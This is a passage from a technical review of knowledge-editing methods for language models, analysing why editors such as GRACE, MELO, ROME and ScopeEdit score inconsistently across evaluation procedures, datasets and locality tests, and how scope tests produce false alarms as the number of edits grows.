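*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines lifelong normalization, a different way to control updates. Several recent editors use it to adjust each edit's gradient with statistics from all edits so far. In the simplest form, the editor subtracts the running average from the new gradient and divides the result by the running standard deviation. Removing this normalization caused immediate collapse.

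Subtracting the average can reduce interference because it removes what the edits' gradients have in common. Suppose two edits have gradients (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), and the running average is (5, 0, 0). The original gradients point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96. After subtraction they are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a general increase in gradient size from making every later update larger.

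*More Edits, More Stable* proves that this normalization, combined with a penalty on large updates, makes successive updates increasingly perpendicular and keeps their size bounded. Early edits can help later ones because they improve the running statistics. The paper's editor, StableEdit, therefore adds a warm-up stage before editing. It also removes correlations between the gradient's components. StableEdit remained stable over tens of thousands to millions of facts.

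Normalization controls how updates interact, but it doesn't restrict an edit to the questions it should affect. UltraEdit also normalizes with running statistics, yet its locality was poor in HoReN's experiments.

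## How the systems are tested and why their scores disagree

Published scores for the same editor on the same dataset can differ widely. On ZsRE, Yu and colleagues measured a generalization of 94% for GRACE and 97% for their own system, MELO. When Li and colleagues ran both systems as baselines for ELDER, GRACE scored less than 0.5%, while MELO scored 66% on GPT2-XL and 43% on LLaMA2-7B. In the HoReN experiments, Fang and colleagues measured 2% to 5% for GRACE after 1,000 edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored the answers from the same GRACE edits in two ways and got very different results.

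The table compares these generalization scores. The first row comes from the MELO experiments and the next two from the ELDER experiments. The two rows for Llama-2-7b-chat come from Yang and colleagues' single edits, and the last row comes from the HoReN experiments.

| Base model | How the answer is scored | GRACE | MELO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Overlap with the right answer (F1) | 0.94 | 0.97 |
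| GPT2-XL | Whole answer | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Whole answer | 0.005 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Matching tokens, with the earlier ones supplied | 0.32 | – |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Free answer to a question with an instruction, graded by another model | 0.03 | – |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Matching tokens in a free answer | 0.05 | – |

### Supplied tokens and free generation

Many editing studies use teacher forcing, which gives the model the question and the beginning of the right answer and has it predict only the next token. One of Yang and colleagues' edits concerns the photographer Grete Stern's marriage to Horacio Coppola. If the model splits his name into four tokens, two per word, and hasn't learned about the marriage, it will get the first token of each word wrong. It is then given the right token and can easily predict the second, so it still scores 0.5. If the same model generates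 the whole answer itself, it continues from its own wrong beginning and produces a different name.

This partial credit explains much of the disagreement among GRACE's low scores. With supplied tokens, GRACE scored 0.26 to 0.35 on ZsRE rewordings across the three models that Yang and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues had measured 0.36 for an unedited LLaMA-2-7B. Li and colleagues' GRACE score of 0.46% is also close to their unedited model's 0.37%. All these scores are roughly what one would expect if hardly any rewording matched its entry and the base model answered instead.

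Yang and colleagues also built a new test set, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three question-answering datasets. They made each edit separately on the original model and used only questions that the model had answered wrongly. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editors averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier papers. The new questions explain little of the difference, since average reliability on ZsRE across models and editors fell from 0.956 to 0.438 when only the testing procedure changed.

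To find out which parts of the procedure mattered, Yang and colleagues ran a smaller test on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table shows reliability for three of the editors. Each column keeps the changes made in the columns to its left.

| Editor and prompt | Tokens supplied | Model writes freely | Another model grades the answer | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, question alone | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.301 |
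| WISE, question alone | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.046 |
| ROME, question alone | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.478 |
| GRACE, with instruction | 0.412 | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| WISE, with instruction | 0.838 | 0.592 | 0.482 | 0.108 |
| ROME, with instruction | 0.930 | 0.851 | 0.783 | 0.556 |

When the prompt is the question alone, most of the drop in score comes in the last column, where the test no longer cuts off the output at the length of the right answer. Without the cutoff, one model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" repeatedly, and another gave the requested name, Mary Kom, then discussed her boxing career. The grader often rejected such answers. Running on is a defect, but a different one from failing to store the fact. Training each edit with an end-of-answer marker might remove much of it.

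Adding a task instruction to the question lowered GRACE's reliability from 0.998 to 0.412, presumably because the instruction changed the hidden state so much that GRACE's scope test no longer matched the query to its key. ROME, which has no scope test, lost only 0.055. GRACE's 0.412 is mostly partial credit, since it scored 0.036 when the model wrote freely. In the last column, ROME did better with the instruction than without it, because the instruction helped the model stop writing.

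Supplied tokens can therefore reverse a ranking. On ZsRE with Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE scored 0.999 and ROME 0.964 under the usual procedure, but WISE scored 0.139 and ROME 0.741 under the realistic one. But ROME's advantage is limited to single edits. After 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits, its score under the realistic procedure was 0.001 on every model. A fine-tuning method called FT-M averaged 0.405, and the other editors averaged about 0.03.

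GRACE's entries were probably not taking effect in Yang and colleagues' sequential test, apparently because of a software problem. With supplied tokens, GRACE scored only 0.37 to 0.42 on the edited questions, almost exactly what it had scored on rewordings after single edits. An exact repeat of an edited question should lie at distance 0 from its key, and Fang and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.99 for GRACE after 10,000 edits.

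Yang and colleagues tested no system with switchable low-rank adapters, so how far these systems' scores would fall is unknown. HoReN's scores come from free generation, but Fang and colleagues cut the output at the right answer's length, so a reliability of 0.99 doesn't show that the model would stop in the right place. Perplexity, the measure in the Hallucination setting, is always computed with the correct earlier tokens supplied. At MELO's perplexity of 1.04, a model sampling freely would reproduce a whole 20-token sentence about 46% of the time, since 1.04⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.46.

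Huang's test of RRDA, which compares the probabilities of two answers, is even less demanding. A model passes if it gives the new answer a probability of 2% and the old one 1%, although it would most likely write something else. To compare SCR with other editors, He et al. had the models generate answers freely, because supplied tokens exaggerate how well a model recalls an edit.

### Why GRACE and MELO did well on T5-Small

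Partial credit can't explain GRACE's 0.94 in the MELO experiments, because the unedited T5-Small scores only 0.31 on the edits. One likely cause is that the base model, T5, has hidden states better suited to matching. Hartvigsen and colleagues had cautioned that choosing the tokens for the key and the value is "more nuanced" in models that generate text from left to right.

But choosing different tokens barely improves GRACE's generalization. In HoReN's ablation, GRACE scored only 0.07 with the same averaged keys as HoReN, compared with 0.05 in the main experiment. Switching from distances to angles helped much more, so the distance test was a larger part of the problem.

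Unequal tuning may also have contributed. Fang and colleagues chose HoReN's threshold separately for each model but used GRACE's published settings, including a starting radius of 1, for every model. Those settings clearly failed on the largest model (32 billion parameters), where GRACE's reliability was 0.46 after 100 edits and 0.43 after 10,000. Forgetting would have produced a steady decline, so GRACE had probably failed to learn more than half of the answers.

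Li and colleagues tuned ELDER's number of adapters and the weight of its guidance loss using generalization, one of the two main measures they report. They adapted the baselines' original programs to new models and data. Yu and colleagues had published MELO settings for BERT, T5 and GPT2-XL but not for LLaMA2-7B, which may need a different radius.

Failure to recognize rewordings explains only part of MELO's fall from 0.97 to 43%. On LLaMA2-7B, its reliability was 65%, so about a third of the edits failed even in their original wording. On GPT2-XL, reliability was 71% and generalization 66%, so nearly all the loss came from edits that failed in their original wording. The change of measure from F1, which gives credit for partly right answers, also makes the fall look larger.

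Scores also depend on how researchers divide the rewordings of each question between edits and tests. For the MELO experiments, Yu and colleagues split them equally, so a held-out wording could match any of several stored ones. Suppose each stored wording has a 0.3 probability of covering a new one. Generalization would be 0.3 with one stored wording and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 with five if the chances were independent. Real wordings resemble one another, so the gain is smaller, but it still gives this design an advantage over HoReN's, which usually has one edited wording and one test wording for each fact.

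These causes don't explain all the disagreement. On CounterFact, Li and colleagues report 63% generalization for GRACE on LLaMA2-7B, while Yang and colleagues got 0.11 on the chat version of the same model, even with supplied tokens. Misses can't account for the 63%, because the unedited model answers when GRACE misses, and it got less than 1% of the edits right. Including some of the test rewordings among the edits would have made GRACE's task easier, but the same split should also have helped it on ZsRE, where it scored 0.46%.

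### Where the out-of-scope questions come from

QAEdit pairs the edit about Grete Stern with an out-of-scope question about when a clock tower in London was built. An editor can pass this test even if it can't tell a question about her marriage from one about her birthplace. ZsRE's out-of-scope questions are usually just as unrelated to the edits, whereas WikiBigEdit's closely resemble them.

Locality scores differ greatly between datasets, both for HoReN's lookup and for AlphaEdit's shared weights. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, HoReN's locality was 0.99 on ZsRE and 0.65 on WikiBigEdit, while AlphaEdit's was 0.74 and 0.19. A locality score is hard to interpret without knowing which questions produced it. The dataset also mattered in Huang's comparison of routers for RRDA, where the best router on one dataset was the worst on another.

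### Facts that follow from an edit

Researchers disagree about whether an edit that names a new UK prime minister should also change the answer to "Where was the UK prime minister born?" A test counts the new answer as a success if it treats the question as in scope, and as a failure if the question is in its locality set. If the test has no such questions, the change doesn't affect the score. The list of dependent relations in RippleEdits reduces the risk of counting a correct update as a failure.

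Many newer studies give implied facts their own score, called portability. The term, as He and colleagues use it, covers questions that use another name for the subject, reverse the relation, or need further reasoning. These questions vary greatly in difficulty. One that uses another name is close to a rewording, while one about a prime minister's birthplace requires a second fact that the edit doesn't contain.

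A system's generalization score can depend heavily on whether implied facts are scored separately. Suppose an editor correctly answers 90 of 100 reworded questions and 35 of 100 questions about implied facts. Its generalization score is 0.90 if only the rewordings count and about 0.63 if both groups do. A system with a very strict scope test can score well on rewordings, but it will send most questions about implied facts to the base model, which still gives the old answer.

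### ScopeEdit: successful edits with the wrong scope

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, studied scope in models that handle both images and text. They first examined M-ORE, an earlier editor, on LLaVA-v1.5, counting only edits that succeeded on the original request. Of these, 62.2% also had the right scope, 28.6% failed on reworded questions or changed images, 7.2% affected out-of-scope inputs, and 2.0% did both. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which were 0.8 for generalization and 0.95 for locality.

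Their own editor, ScopeEdit, writes edits into shared weights through two low-rank updates:

*ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂*

The matrices *A₁* and *A₂* stay fixed and use perpendicular directions, so only *B₁* and *B₂* change. The first update learns every edit. The second is meant to carry an edit over between text and images, and a gate controls how much each edit may change it:

*γ = σ(β(c − τ)) × (shorter length / longer length)*

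Here *A₂* reduces the hidden states for the text and the image to two vectors with fewer dimensions, *c* is the cosine between those vectors, and the lengths are theirs. The constants *τ* and *β* set the gate's threshold and sharpness. If *β(c − τ)* is 1 and the lengths are 2 and 4, the gate is 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.37, so the edit changes *B₂* by 37% of the full amount.

Unlike ALOE's gates, ScopeEdit's gate acts only during editing. Afterwards, every input passes through both updates, so ScopeEdit has no scope test. The gate still affects which inputs an edit changes. After 100 image-caption edits to LLaVA-v1.5, keeping the gate fully open raised generalization to changed images from 86.5% to 89.8%, but lowered locality from 98.2% to 95.0% on text and from 91.6% to 89.8% on images.

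ScopeEdit's results also show that a locality score can depend heavily on the test set. After 100 edits to BLIP2-OPT, ScopeEdit's image locality was 97.2% on the captioning data and 10.5% on VLKEB, a collection of more realistic questions about images. It was only 13.5% on VLKEB after a single edit, so most of the gap must come from the questions or how they are scored rather than from the accumulation of edits.

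The locality formula printed in the ScopeEdit study also differs from the usual one because it compares the model after each edit with the model just before that edit, rather than with the base model. A model could move far from the base model over a hundred small steps and still score close to 1 at every step.

VLKEB measures portability with questions about facts that the edits imply. On LLaVA-v1.5, ScopeEdit's portability was 61% after 100 edits, and its reliability was 94%. However, some of these questions may not depend on the edits. On BLIP2-OPT, reliability fell from 98% after one edit to 81% after 100, while portability rose from 34% to 37%. If the model needed the edited facts to answer, portability should have fallen too. The unedited model's score on the same questions would show how much the edits contributed, but the comparison doesn't include it.

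### The scope test as a detector

A scope test makes the same kinds of errors as any other detector. It misses when an in-scope input activates no edit, and it gives a false alarm when an out-of-scope input activates one. With many edits, an in-scope input can also activate the wrong edit.

False alarms become more likely as the store of edits grows. If each of *N* edits fires on an unrelated input with probability *p*, and the edits fire independently, the chance that at least one fires is

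*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

Suppose *p*, the chance that a given edit fires on an unrelated input, is 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 edits, at least one edit fires on 1.0% of unrelated inputs. With 10,000 edits the share is 9.5%, and with 50,000 it is 39%. To keep the share at 1% with 50,000 edits, each edit could fire on only about one unrelated input in 5 million.

In this example, a test with 1,000 edits would show a locality of about 0.99, which gives little indication of what happens at 50,000 edits. Researchers could learn more from the same data by counting each false match between an edit and an unrelated question. With 1,000 unrelated questions, there are a million pairs, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about ten false matches.

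#### Why real errors are not independent

HoReN's results show that assuming independent errors is too pessimistic for the unrelated questions used to test it. Fang and colleagues measured its locality on ZsRE as 0.98 after 2,000 edits and 0.89 after 50,000. If errors were independent, 25 times as many edits would have lowered locality to about 0.60 (0.98²⁵). The comparison is rough because locality measures matching tokens rather than false alarms, but rounding can't explain so large a difference.

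Errors cluster because inputs differ in how many edits they resemble. An unrelated question of the form "Who is the director of ...?" may lie close to hundreds of stored questions, while a request to fix a computer program lies far from all of them. When HoReN averaged over too much of the prompt, its false matches came from unrelated questions that began like the edits.

Suppose that 10% of unrelated inputs resemble the edits, and that each edit fires on one of these with probability 1 in 10,000 and never on the rest. The average rate is still 1 in 100,000. But with 50,000 edits, at least one edit fires on about 9.9% of unrelated inputs, compared with 39% if all unrelated inputs were equally likely to trigger an edit. The figure is lower because only the inputs that resemble the edits can trigger one, and nearly all of them do. With 1,000 edits, the figures are 0.95% and 1.0%, so the two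 cases would be hard to distinguish in a test with that few edits.

The clustering of false alarms is less reassuring if users often ask the kind of question that triggers them. People tend to edit facts that matter to a model's users, and those users probably ask about the same subjects. A locality set taken from another dataset contains few such questions, so testing on it may produce far fewer false alarms than real use would.

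#### How often users ask about an edit

The usual evaluations contain similar numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope questions, but most questions to a deployed model are probably out of scope. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 questions are in scope, and that the scope test detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It then activates an edit correctly 90 times and wrongly 990 times, so only about one activation in twelve is correct.

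Locality scores can hide false alarms, because an adapter that is on when it should be off may leave the answer unchanged, as LadderEdit's usually did. A low generalization score can mean either that the scope test missed the rewording or that the stored answer was faulty. Measuring the scope test directly helps separate these causes. ALOE's gate averaged 0.057 on reworded requests, which showed that most of its failures were misses by the scope test.

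Combining the measures into one score again hides the type of error, and the choice of average can change which editor ranks higher. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, GRACE scored 0.99 for reliability, 0.06 for generalization and 1.00 for locality, while WISE scored 0.37, 0.36 and 0.98. GRACE has the higher ordinary average, 0.68 to 0.57, but WISE has the higher geometric mean, 0.51 to 0.38. Fang and colleagues use the geometric mean, which a single very low score reduces more sharply.

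### How little the tests cover behavioural edits

Nearly all of these results concern short facts. The main exception is SERAC's experiment on a chatbot's sentiment. The edits in HoReN's tests on longer passages change what the model knows about a subject, and those in the ScopeEdit experiments change its answers to questions about images. Neither set of experiments tests a new way of responding across many situations.

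Of the tasks used to test the adapter systems, the court-document task comes closest to a behavioural edit, because a changed rule should carry over to documents that were never edited. But Yu and colleagues measured MELO's generalization only on ZsRE, so the court results show whether MELO kept the corrected labels and left the labels for older cases unchanged, not whether it learned the new rule.

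Methods that work for editing facts may not work for instructions about behavior. A factual edit usually names a subject, which a router can detect, and a few rewordings cover much of its scope. An instruction to be more cautious about medical advice has no single subject, and a question about a child's fever may share no words with one about mixing painkillers. Scoring is also harder because many different replies can follow the instruction, so a test can't just compare tokens with one right answer.

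A behavioural edit could also cause more false alarms than a factual edit, since it has to respond to many more inputs. If it wrongly fired on one unrelated input in a thousand, it would cause as many false alarms as 100 of the factual edits in the calculation above.
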